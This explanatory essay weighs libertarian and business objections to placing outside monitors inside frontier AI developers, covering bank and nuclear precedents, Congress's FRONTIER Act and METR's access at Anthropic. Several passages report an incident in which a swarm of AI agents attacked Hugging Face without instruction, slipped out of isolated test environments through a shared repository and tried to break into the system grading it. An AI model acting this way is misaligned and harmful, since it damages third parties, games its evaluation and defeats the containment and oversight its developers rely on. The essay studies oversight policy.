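# Libertarian and business objections to embedded monitoring of AI developers

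## What is embedded monitoring, and who wants it in AI companies?

Embedded monitoring is continuous oversight of a company by outsiders who work inside it and can see its staff, systems and decisions. US bank regulators and the US nuclear regulator have practised forms of it for decades. In 2026 policy writers and the head of one large AI company pressed for it at frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The monitors would have almost as much access as employees, and would check how a company builds and controls its models while the work is under way. Libertarians, investors and some companies object because they expect government abuse, high costs, slower innovation, protection of the largest firms from competition, and leaks of secrets. The strength of each objection depends on who the monitors are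 and what they may do, and current proposals differ widely on both.

Outsiders already have other ways to learn about a model. They can read what its developer publishes, but they see only what the developer chose to write. They can test a finished model before release, as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, did with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. These testers learn about one model but little about the company, and their time is limited. Some have had more than 20 working days before a release, some less than a week, and some none. Auditors who come once or twice a year can examine records and procedures, but they mostly see work already done, and the company knows the dates in advance. Pre-release approval, a rule that a model may not be released until an authority has cleared it, gives that authority strong control over releases but none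 over models the company keeps for its own use. Embedded monitors would be present at the company between audits and releases.

### Who the monitors are and what they may do

Voluntary private monitors are outside evaluators whom a company chooses to admit and can send away. Mandated private monitors do similar work, but the law requires the company to let them in, much as it requires a listed company to have an auditor. Government monitors are public officials stationed in the company. The distinction matters most for the constitutional and libertarian objections, since a company that invites a nonprofit into its offices is in a very different legal position from one that must make room for federal officials.

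A monitor may have up to three powers: observing, reporting and halting. Observing means reading internal documents and logs, sitting in on meetings and questioning staff. Reporting means telling someone outside the company what the monitor has seen. The recipient may be a regulator who keeps the information confidential or may be the public, and companies care a great deal which. Halting means stopping a training run, the internal use of a model or its release. A monitor without the power to halt can still cause a halt if whoever receives the report can order one. Most serious proposals for AI work this way, as do the two established systems that supporters cite.

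### Bank examiners and resident inspectors

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, stations examiners at the largest ones. The Federal Reserve oversees the banks' parent companies, and in 2014 it had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest.

A large bank's supervisors spend most of their time reading the daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports it sends them on its business lines and risks. They also meet regularly with people at every level, from board members to specialists in a single product, and might ask a manager how he became comfortable with a particular decision. Each year the team plans which subjects to examine more deeply. Examiners first look at whether the bank has a sound process for finding and managing its own risks. They check the underlying data when a question is important enough or when they suspect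 that the bank's summary is misleading. If they find a fault, they demand in writing that the bank correct it. The agency issues formal orders and fines, and the examiners' findings stay confidential.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, keeps resident inspectors at the country's 54 nuclear power plants. Its rules require operators to give inspectors an office and the same immediate access as regular employees, and forbid staff from telling each other that an inspector has arrived. Inspectors spend part of each day in the control room, attend the plant's morning meeting, walk through the equipment areas, and watch a test or repair. They send their findings to a regional office of the commission, which publishes inspection reports. An inspector who sees a danger raises it with the operator and with superiors, but only the commission can order the operator to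 shut down a reactor.

In both systems, the people on site observe, and the agency behind them keeps the power to order a halt. The systems differ in publicity and, slightly, in how much they need an office on site. Someone has to inspect a reactor in person, while a bank examiner can see almost everything they need on a screen, and British bank regulators mostly do without permanent staff on the premises. AI development resembles banking in this respect. A monitor is embedded if they have standing access to one company and a long acquaintance with it. An office on site helps with both but isn't strictly necessary.

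### The argument for people inside

Peter Wills makes the fullest argument for government monitors in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a summary of a longer legal article. He begins by noting that AI regulation can fail either by stifling innovation or by not reducing the risks. Detailed rules are prone to both failures because the technology changes fast and many of the worst risks are still speculative, so legislators would have to guess. Supervision, as he uses the term, combines wide powers to gather information with discretion over how to respond. This lets a government learn first and intervene only where it finds a reason to.

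For AI, Wills would begin with a statute that forbids certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would receive regular reports, ask for more information when something worried them, and observe internal meetings. At first they might do little more than pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

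Wills himself lists the drawbacks. Discretion conflicts with the rule of law and can become arbitrary. Officials may defer to an industry that pays far more than they earn, or may use their powers too zealously. Companies may not know how to comply, the remit may grow, and a regulator that holds companies' secrets becomes a target for hackers. Wills judges that these drawbacks are not enough to reject the idea, relying on the record of other industries, including aviation, nuclear power and drug safety. That record is weaker support than it looks, since supervision may survive in an industry because it works or because a famous accident made it politically impossible to remove. Banks and reactors also have agreed measures of danger, such as a reactor's estimated frequency of core damage, but there is no agreed measure of how safe an AI model is. Supporters see this gap as a reason to prefer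 judgement to fixed rules, while people who distrust officials will fear that judgement because there is so little to check it against.

Many industries have supervisors, but few besides banking and nuclear power assign permanent teams to single firms or sites. Supporters of what they call dedicated continuous supervision give several reasons for these exceptions. Firms learn to satisfy predictable checks while missing their point. Very complex organisations are hard to understand from a distance, and trouble can develop between inspections. An accident would do enough harm to justify an expensive regime, and there are few enough firms to make it affordable. These conditions all plausibly hold for frontier AI, with between three and six American companies at the frontier. The small number of firms is the condition least likely to last, because abilities that only the leaders have today tend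 to become cheaper to reproduce. A regime designed for five companies would need lighter tiers if it had to cover fifty.

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, wants private monitors with government backing. He argues that many of the gravest risks come from choices about how to set up a training run, or about the environments in which a model learns by trial and reward. People make those choices long before there is a product to test. A company may also use a model internally well before anyone outside knows of it. About a week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it disclosed that it was already using a stronger model in-house. Leicht concludes that monitors should watch the company itself. He pictures a few people from an outside organisation who are in OpenAI's internal chat, sit in its cafeteria, look through logs, ask executives for conversations and have a direct line to government.

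The timing argument is strong against pre-release approval and one-off tests. It is less decisive against a good audit regime with a right to look at internal work. Even then, an auditor who gets access on request must already suspect a problem to know what to ask for, whereas an embedded monitor in the company's chat channel may come across it.

Leicht gives four reasons for using private monitors instead of government officials. The government lacks the necessary talent. Several departments are fighting over who runs AI policy, so expertise built inside one may go to waste if another wins. Outside evaluators already have working relationships with the developers' safety teams, whereas people would stop talking in a chat channel that included officials. His last reason is that officials inside companies would be too intrusive. He compares this with the Chinese Communist Party's practice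 of placing political officials in firms, and calls his preference for third parties "fundamentally a libertarian impulse". His monitors would investigate incidents, assess safety practice and alert an official who can intervene if something looks catastrophic. Any further step would need a separate government decision.

Leicht concedes that his plan has a weakness. He doubts that Congress will act in time, so he would begin by having the White House tell companies what it expects, relying on their reluctance to find out what would happen if they refused. He calls this arrangement objectionable but would accept it. For a reader worried about arbitrary power, a monitor backed only by informal White House pressure may be worse than one backed by a statute, even if the monitor works for a private organisation. Leicht also admits that evaluators may grow too friendly with the companies they monitor.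 He thinks this risk is greater while companies can choose whether to let evaluators in, which is an argument for making access mandatory.

### From the Hugging Face incident to the November essay

Embedded monitoring might have remained an idea in policy papers without the events of the summer. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI models that act on computers with little human direction, carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, described the swarm as a fanatically devoted collective. By his account, the attacks had nothing to do with the agents' task, agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to break into the system that graded its performance. The swarm injured nobody and did little economic damage. METR investigated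 and published its findings in late August. According to Leicht, METR's evaluators had six days, and then had to explain what OpenAI had not let them do.

Amodei, who runs OpenAI's close competitor Anthropic, did not treat the episode as one company's failure. Similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He stated this as a fear, without showing how he arrived at it. He was also concerned that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

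Amodei's essay, published on 12 September, proposed a plan in three steps. The first was embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would give a third-party team ongoing, employee-like access so that the team could verify whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge the alignment of models (whether they reliably pursue what their makers intend) and of the training processes behind them. The second step was coordination among companies in democratic countries, including limits on the rate of progress, and the third was coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei cited bank supervision as the precedent for embedded evaluators. He put them first because, without someone inside, no rival or government could tell whether a company that promised to slow down had done so. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and Amodei asked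 governments to require the same of the other frontier companies.

Other groups asked for more familiar kinds of compulsion. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allies including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders calling for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They did not ask for resident monitors in the letter. They argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow.

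On 29 September, by contrast, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which creates no legal duty. ("Super intelligence" is the president's new term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers: internal controls that track a model's abilities and alignment during training and use; an internal team that checks whether those controls work; an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again; and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems found. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms similarly.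 Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that it names no common, government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method.

Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his own across the industry. This overstates the similarity, because a company could satisfy the external layer with a yearly visit from an auditor of its choice, and none of the four layers calls for employee-like access.

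Anthropic developed its own programme around the same time. In September it announced work with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It took a larger step on 15 October when, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture (the technical design of the models). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practice. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

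According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague who studies alignment risk. It withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, where the stakes justify it. METR keeps the team's work hidden even from its own researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic wants embedded evaluators to have deep expertise, independence (no shares in the company and no financial reliance on it), access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. It compares the team to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect. One large difference is that a bank cannot dismiss its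 examiners.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, is in this tier for now and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and may publish without approval, subject to redactions they can contest. The top tier adds employee-like access, which only METR has. OpenAI has its own assessor programme, and critics note that both companies pick their own reviewers.

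In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed turning the voluntary step into law, based on five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep recursive self-improvement from becoming complete, and would pace the advance of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still rejected a stop or a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. A leading developer was now asking Congress to require monitors at every frontier company, including its rivals, which gives critics who suspect self-interest a specific proposal to examine.

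### What the bills in Congress would require

The Great American AI Act came first, on 4 June. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) described a 269-page bipartisan bill that would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and suspend state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours. Audits twice a year would fall well short of the continuous presence that embedded monitoring involves.

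The same framework produced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July with bipartisan backing (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). It is the most developed federal proposal for mandated private monitors. Its duties rise with a developer's size, and the heaviest fall on "very large" frontier developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. Section 5 requires each of these developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that holds a government licence and has shown its independence from the AI industry (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). The IVO must carry out an "ongoing assessment" of whether the developer keeps catastrophic risk to an acceptable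 level. This assessment also covers models that the developer uses only internally, which answers part of Leicht's complaint about timing.

The IVO must report at least every six months, simultaneously to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, so the company cannot edit the findings before the government sees them. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough. A redacted copy goes on the developer's website within 30 days of the original report. If new information overturns an earlier finding, the IVO must send a supplementary report within a week.

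A developer must give the IVO "timely access upon request" to unredacted materials, records, personnel and systems, as far as the assessment reasonably needs them. This is a strong right to observe, but the IVO has to request access, and the clause doesn't require the developer to provide desks, standing logins or a seat in meetings. It requires less than the arrangement METR has at Anthropic. The Under Secretary would write the minimum requirements for assessments and could perhaps include on-site work, and an IVO and a developer could also agree to it themselves.

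If an IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it could not halt the model itself but would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. No other federal authority could restrict a model on these grounds. The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties of their own on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, in line with the aim of preventing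 what the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte calls a "patchwork" of state rules. California and a few other states have taken up the IVO model themselves. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive has endorsed the federal bill, which would make third-party safety reviews compulsory.

In the Senate, the Republican leader John Thune, the Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar spent September negotiating a different design, closer to government monitoring. Developers would owe a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Negotiators were aiming for a federal power to block the release of unsafe models, and companies could challenge a block in court, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The Commerce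 Secretary could also demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), published a few days later. The reported terms did not include stationing officials at the companies, and the structure was still under negotiation.

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, evaluators would not need a licence under the draft, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft is less strict on both points than the FRONTIER Act, but Amodei's November principles go further than the draft, with embedded evaluators and speed limits.

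None of these proposals had become law by early December. In September LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The Senate talks had stalled by the end of that month, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that the negotiators could even introduce a bill before the elections of 3 November. Trump had already suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI companies, arguing that existing law was adequate. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced in the next one. For now METR's six evaluators are at Anthropic at the company's invitation, and no federal statute requires any other frontier developer to host resident monitors.

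## Why do libertarians distrust regulators inside firms?

Libertarians think that people should be free to use their property as they wish so long as they don't violate anyone else's rights, and that the state should do little beyond protecting those rights. On that view, METR's place at Anthropic is unobjectionable because Anthropic asked for it, but a law shouldn't impose the same arrangement on companies that didn't. David Sacks, an investor who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, made this distinction the day after Amodei's September essay, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprinted. He wrote that if Anthropic and OpenAI found their unreleased models frightening, they should go ahead and slow down, but they should stop pretending that they needed the same evaluators to police their competitors.

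That line draws on four older arguments, which concern property, the burden of proof, knowledge, and the incentives of officials. Libertarian writers have mostly aimed these arguments at licensing, pre-release approval and public ownership of AI companies. But some of the arguments apply much better than others to a monitor who works inside a company and has access to its systems.

### Property and consent

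Libertarians who argue from consent hold that a company's owners may decide who enters its offices and reads its records, and that the state may override that decision only to stop or remedy a violation of someone's rights. On this view, a developer that has harmed no one has violated no one's rights, so the state may not force it to admit a monitor, however useful the monitor would be.

If this argument is right, it counts against mandated private monitors as much as against officials, since the owners have refused both. It doesn't count against monitors a developer accepts by contract. A large customer, for example, could insist on a monitor as a condition of buying, and a developer that objected could look for other customers. Manne (2014), in *Permissionless innovation does not mean “no contracts required”*, complained about people who confuse freedom from regulators with freedom from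 other people's contract terms.

Consent is harder to judge when the request comes from the government. In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), both of the libertarian Cato Institute, discuss President Trump's idea of "voluntary" federal stakes in AI companies. They point out that companies subject to federal contracts, antitrust scrutiny and energy policy cannot bargain with Washington on ordinary market terms. The same problem applies to Leicht's stopgap, in which the White House would informally press companies to accept private monitors. The monitors would be voluntary on paper, but a company that gave in to the pressure would not have consented in the sense that matters to a libertarian.

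The usual reply is that putting people at risk can wrong them before anyone gets hurt. A man who stores explosives in his flat endangers neighbours who never agreed to it. Even Thierer (2016), whose book *Permissionless Innovation* argues for leaving inventors alone, accepts that governments may restrict uranium and bazookas. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who describes himself as a classical liberal, adds an economic reason in Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*. Suppose an attacker uses an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic, which Ball valued at $800 billion, could pay for less than a sixth of it. Libertarians generally prefer to let people act and make them pay for any harm, but that remedy fails when the harm exceeds everything the company owns. The company also has little financial reason to prevent losses beyond those that would bankrupt it.

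Thierer thinks precaution might make sense when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. The damage Amodei fears from a botnet would be tangible, large and fairly immediate, but nobody has shown that it is highly probable. Taken literally, the requirement of high probability rules out too many precautions. A 1% chance of Ball's $5 trillion attack is an expected loss of $50 billion, and people routinely pay to guard against dangers much less likely than that.

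Thierer also asks for a benefit-cost analysis of each proposed restriction, which is a more sensible test. On Ball's figure, a monitoring regime that cost $1 billion a year would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of such an attack by one in 5,000. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows the chance of an attack or how far monitors would reduce it. But it suggests that how certain regulators need to be should depend on the power they want to use. Reading a company's logs burdens it far less than suspending its best model, so weaker evidence can justify reading the logs.

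The main case for monitors is that outsiders don't know how dangerous the models are. Libertarians have a good reply, which is that if ignorance were enough to justify entry, the state could enter any company it knew little about. There has to be a further reason to single out frontier developers, and the incidents of the summer partly provide one. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that within a few weeks OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. But the AI Security Institute is a government body, so it isn't obvious that officials are any safer than the companies.

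OpenAI caused harm in the Hugging Face attack. Other developers that a general law would cover may have harmed no one, so a strict defender of property would want the remedy to apply only to OpenAI. That limit is less reasonable if the companies train similar agents by similar methods, because one company's accident is then evidence about the others.

### The burden of proof

Thierer prefers "permissionless innovation" as the default for new technology. Under this approach, anyone may try out an invention or business model unless its opponents make a compelling case that it will cause serious harm, and society deals with other problems as they appear. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which requires inventors to prove first that an invention will do no harm.

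Thierer argues that the benefits of new technology have almost always outweighed the harms, and that people discover most dangers, and most remedies, by using things. In Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, he gives the example of planes, trains and automobiles, which were risky at first and became safer because people learned from their failures. In his view, rules written against hypothetical worst cases prevent both the benefits and the learning, so the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to restrict an experiment. He says this is not an absolutist position, and that some cases may call for precaution.

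A monitor who only observes and reports is compatible with most of this, because the company can still train, use and sell its models without anyone's approval. The supervision that Wills proposes conflicts with it more, because a developer would have to submit to it before training a large model. The FRONTIER Act lies in between. It would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model, but the Secretary would have to justify the order, so the burden of proof would stay roughly where Thierer wants it, with the government.

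Pre-release approval puts the burden on the developer. Ball describes one result in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. After an executive order set up a nominally voluntary testing programme, the administration restricted frontier models without knowing what standard would satisfy it. A company that asked to release a model to the general public could only expect to be refused.

Thierer's default also applies to a monitoring law, so the law's supporters would have to show that the benefits of compulsion outweighed its drawbacks and that voluntary arrangements would not be enough. He thinks precaution is often wiser when businesses and families choose it than when the law imposes it on everyone. That view favours the METR model over the FRONTIER Act.

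Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, accept much of the history behind Thierer's view, including the damage that overregulation did to nuclear power. But they argue that support for leaving AI alone usually rests on an unstated doubt that AI will become very powerful. A person can object to the rules for nuclear power stations without wanting an open market in nuclear weapons. If AI may become as important militarily as those weapons, governments will intervene at some point, and they will do it less clumsily if they have already been gathering information. Trial and error works when failures are visible and survivable, but learning from the attack Ball describes would cost $5 trillion.

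Winter and Bullock would start with reports to government and add independent audits later. They estimate that an abandoned Commerce Department rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months, and they argue persuasively that such a rule would be almost no burden. They concede that even ordinary audits are more burdensome than reports, and a resident team reading internal messages is a much greater imposition. They also note that regulatory regimes are hard to change once established. Someone who fears that observers will later acquire the power to halt development could use that point against the whole plan.

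### The knowledge problem

In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek asked how an economy can use knowledge that no single person possesses. Much of this knowledge is local and short-lived, such as a shipper knowing about a half-empty vessel or a manager knowing which machine is idle. Planners cannot collect it all before it goes out of date. Prices make it usable without anyone collecting it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers use less without knowing which mine has closed. Hayek concluded that decisions made by people on the spot, and coordinated by prices, draw on more knowledge than decisions made at the centre.

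The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* extends the argument to AI. Users make billions of queries and millions of corrections. When a product misleads or harms them, its maker has to fix it or lose customers. No federal oversight board could obtain as much information, and an early rule would preserve its drafters' misconceptions.

This is a strong objection to detailed rules, but embedded monitoring is partly an attempt to answer it. A resident monitor can learn why a team dropped a test or dismissed a warning, which someone drafting rules in Washington cannot. Some of this knowledge is hard to write down. Leicht values evaluators who already know the developers' culture because they can tell serious remarks from jokes. According to LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposals for licensed private overseers make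 a similar assumption, that legislators and agencies understand these systems less well than the companies building them.

The reply is that a monitor inside one company learns, at best, what that company knows, and not what a hospital would do with a model, what a small business would pay for it, or how much a delay would harm either of them. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, argues in remarks quoted by Encode that researchers can discover only so much in a laboratory about a technology with so many uses, and that official approval before release would create a false sense of security. Ball agrees that safety depends on use. Anthropic released its Fable model with very tight safeguards, and he thinks that data from large-scale use would have let the company relax them without making the model less safe. The administration withdrew public access before this could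 happen.

The rejoinder is convincing where a monitor would decide whether a model is worth releasing. It matters less for questions about what happens inside the company, such as whether staff ran the tests they had promised. Markets also provide little information about models that nobody outside the company has used. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile account of Amodei's plan, describes how the Hugging Face attack began. OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, an internal set of hacking tasks. Its agents began communicating through a software repository that their isolated test environments shared, and broke into Hugging Face in search of answers. The model had no customers who could have complained or left, but someone watching the test might have noticed what the agents were doing.

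Hayek's followers see competition as a way of discovering which methods work, including methods of making AI safe. They also worry that if monitors carry approved practices from one developer to the next, as Wills hopes, the developers may stop trying different ones. Ball would avoid some of this problem by having auditors at first check each company against its own safety plan. He acknowledges the obvious criticism that the company would be writing the standard by which others judged it.

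A monitor who decides case by case can use more local knowledge than a fixed rule allows, but investors then have less to rely on. The economic historian Robert Higgs, whom The Daily Economy cites, attributed the collapse of private investment in the late 1930s to "regime uncertainty", meaning that owners no longer trusted the rules governing their property to remain stable. Supporters of embedded monitoring can reduce the conflict between local knowledge and predictability by limiting what monitors may order, but they can't eliminate it.

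### What officials want

Public choice theory, which the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock helped to found in the 1960s, assumes that politicians and officials pursue their own interests, as economists usually assume buyers and sellers do. These interests include votes, budgets, promotion and freedom from blame. Because politicians and officials also bear few of the consequences of their decisions, an official with power over a valuable company has the means and a motive to trade favors. On this view, choosing more honest officials only partly solves the problem, and the remedy is to give officials less power.

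The Cato Institute's *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* argues that if the federal government held shares in AI companies, companies would learn that political favour could matter as much as technical merit, and startups would feel pressure to hire lobbyists. This could happen even if nobody took a bribe.

The theory gives conflicting predictions about how monitors would behave. The Daily Economy predicts too much caution, because people blame an agency for an accident but not for a startup that never opened. Thierer expects regulators to side with the companies. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, he quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry comes to identify the public's interest with that of the existing firms. President Carter later asked Kahn to help reform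 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airline routes and prices. Kahn concluded that abolishing it was the only effective way to help consumers.

The same regime could produce both leniency and strictness. A resident monitor who sees the same engineers every day has reasons to be lenient, while a superior who would have to face Congress after a disaster has reasons to be strict. Regulators may also be easy on established companies and hard on newcomers, which would fit George Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation for their own benefit. But if the theory can explain both lenient and harsh monitors, it can't by itself show that embedded monitoring would fail. One also has to look at who appoints the monitors, who pays them, and what they can give or withhold.

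The power to halt is the one an official would be most tempted to trade. According to Ball, developers recover a significant fraction of a frontier model's cost in the first few months after release, so even a short delay is expensive. An official who can impose one has leverage without ever doing so. Monitors who can only report have less to offer, though they still choose what to mention. Private monitors have an interest in fees and future contracts, and if the government licenses them, it can also pressure them. Executives are no less self-interested, as Ball's $5 trillion example shows, so the theory cannot justify trusting companies by default either.

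Powers also outlast the officials who first receive them. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, recalls that within hours of starting his second term, President Trump rescinded an order requiring frontier developers to share safety test results with the government. By May 2026, his administration was reportedly planning to vet models before public release (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026, *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*). A monitoring office would need powers that its designers could tolerate even under an administration they distrusted.

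### How far the critics disagree

Clyde Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, comes closest to rejecting public oversight in any form. In *Welcome to the Machine*, Crews (2026) argues that government misconduct is a bigger threat than misconduct by AI companies, and that the entanglement of government with these companies is the most imminent danger. He counts standards boards and public-private partnerships as entanglement, so he would probably see a private monitor with a government licence as part of the problem, but not one that a company hired for its own reasons.

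Most of the other critics object to particular designs. Thierer now opposes licensing, compliance mandates and extensive review procedures, but he accepts generally applicable regulations. The libertarian magazine Reason opposes an AI approval agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (*We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI*). Nicastro complains in the same magazine that legislators of both parties are losing sight of enormous possible gains (*Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, 2026). Yet Reason's earlier essay on Thierer's book left room for testing, certification and some regulation. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank outside the libertarian movement, also rejects pre-approval but welcomes technical evaluation by a government centre that works with companies (*Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, 2026).

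The Cato writers also accept more government than their critics sometimes suggest. Huddleston and DeHaven want the state to act as a regulator, not an owner, and say AI needs some policy framework. They would start with existing law and address specific applications, such as fraud or cybersecurity. Their colleague Londono argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) that limits on the government's power to sanction AI companies are as urgent as guardrails on the companies. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute attacks a libertarian "do nothing" strategy in *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous* (Washington Examiner, 2026), but that label fits none of these Cato authors.

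Cato's focus on applications still leaves little room for embedded monitors, who watch the developer itself. Ball disagrees with that focus, and he and Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that frontier rules should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Ball has since added that companies may soon change their models daily or even hourly, and he agrees with Leicht that much depends on decisions inside the company.

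Ball says he opposes almost all AI regulation, including pauses and rules against algorithmic discrimination. He makes an exception for catastrophic risk, which he first defined as extreme damage from human misuse of AI. That definition would not cover the Hugging Face attack, since nobody told the agents to carry it out. Under his later, broader proposal, private auditors, perhaps licensed by the government, would be "deeply embedded within the labs" and would also examine how companies control recursive self-improvement. He prefers private bodies because they can pay experts more, buy computing power faster and win acceptance abroad more easily. Ball was about to join OpenAI when he wrote the proposal, so he had a personal stake in how the government would treat frontier developers.

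Ball disagrees with other libertarians partly about tactics. Many of them, he writes, deny that catastrophic risks exist because they fear what the state will do about them. He shares the fear but expects the national security agencies to seek control of powerful models anyway, so he thinks libertarians should help define a limited role for the state while they can. The restrictions of 2026 support his prediction that the government would step in, but they don't show that private auditors would have satisfied it. A frightened government might also find it convenient to take over an organisation that was already inside every developer.

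Leicht is less libertarian than his remark about a "libertarian impulse" suggests. He would want the government to be able to steer AI development and shut it down, even if he expected things to go well. He is libertarian only in preferring private monitors to government officials. He concedes that the monitors would need government oversight and that a later government might absorb some of them. Crews warns against this kind of entanglement.

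## Could the government abuse the monitors' access?

The entanglement Crews fears could begin with informal pressure, without a takeover. Officials who have people inside a company, or get regular reports from someone there, learn what its executives want, what worries them and which projects are running late. They can also speak to those executives in private. Because the government also controls contracts and export licences, officials can ask for things that no law requires, and the company may agree without being threatened. A court then has no order to review, and the public may never learn of the request.

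A monitor who only observes and reports could give the government a better idea of where pressure on a company would work, and a private channel for applying it. The monitor doesn't give the government a new way to punish the company, so critics have to show that officials misuse this kind of knowledge and contact, and that they couldn't do as much damage without the monitor's access.

### Censorship, surveillance and Chinese party officials

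Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March, raised this fear on the All-In podcast on 7 November, four days after Democrats won the midterm elections. In remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker, a site that republishes political news, he said he expects Democrats to push for a federal department of AI that would have to approve every frontier model. Its regulators would give a company "notes" on its model, which the company would have to address before releasing it. Sacks thinks the notes would cover misinformation and dissent, as the government's demands on social media companies did during the pandemic. He predicts "a surveillance and censorship state that's turbocharged by superintelligence".

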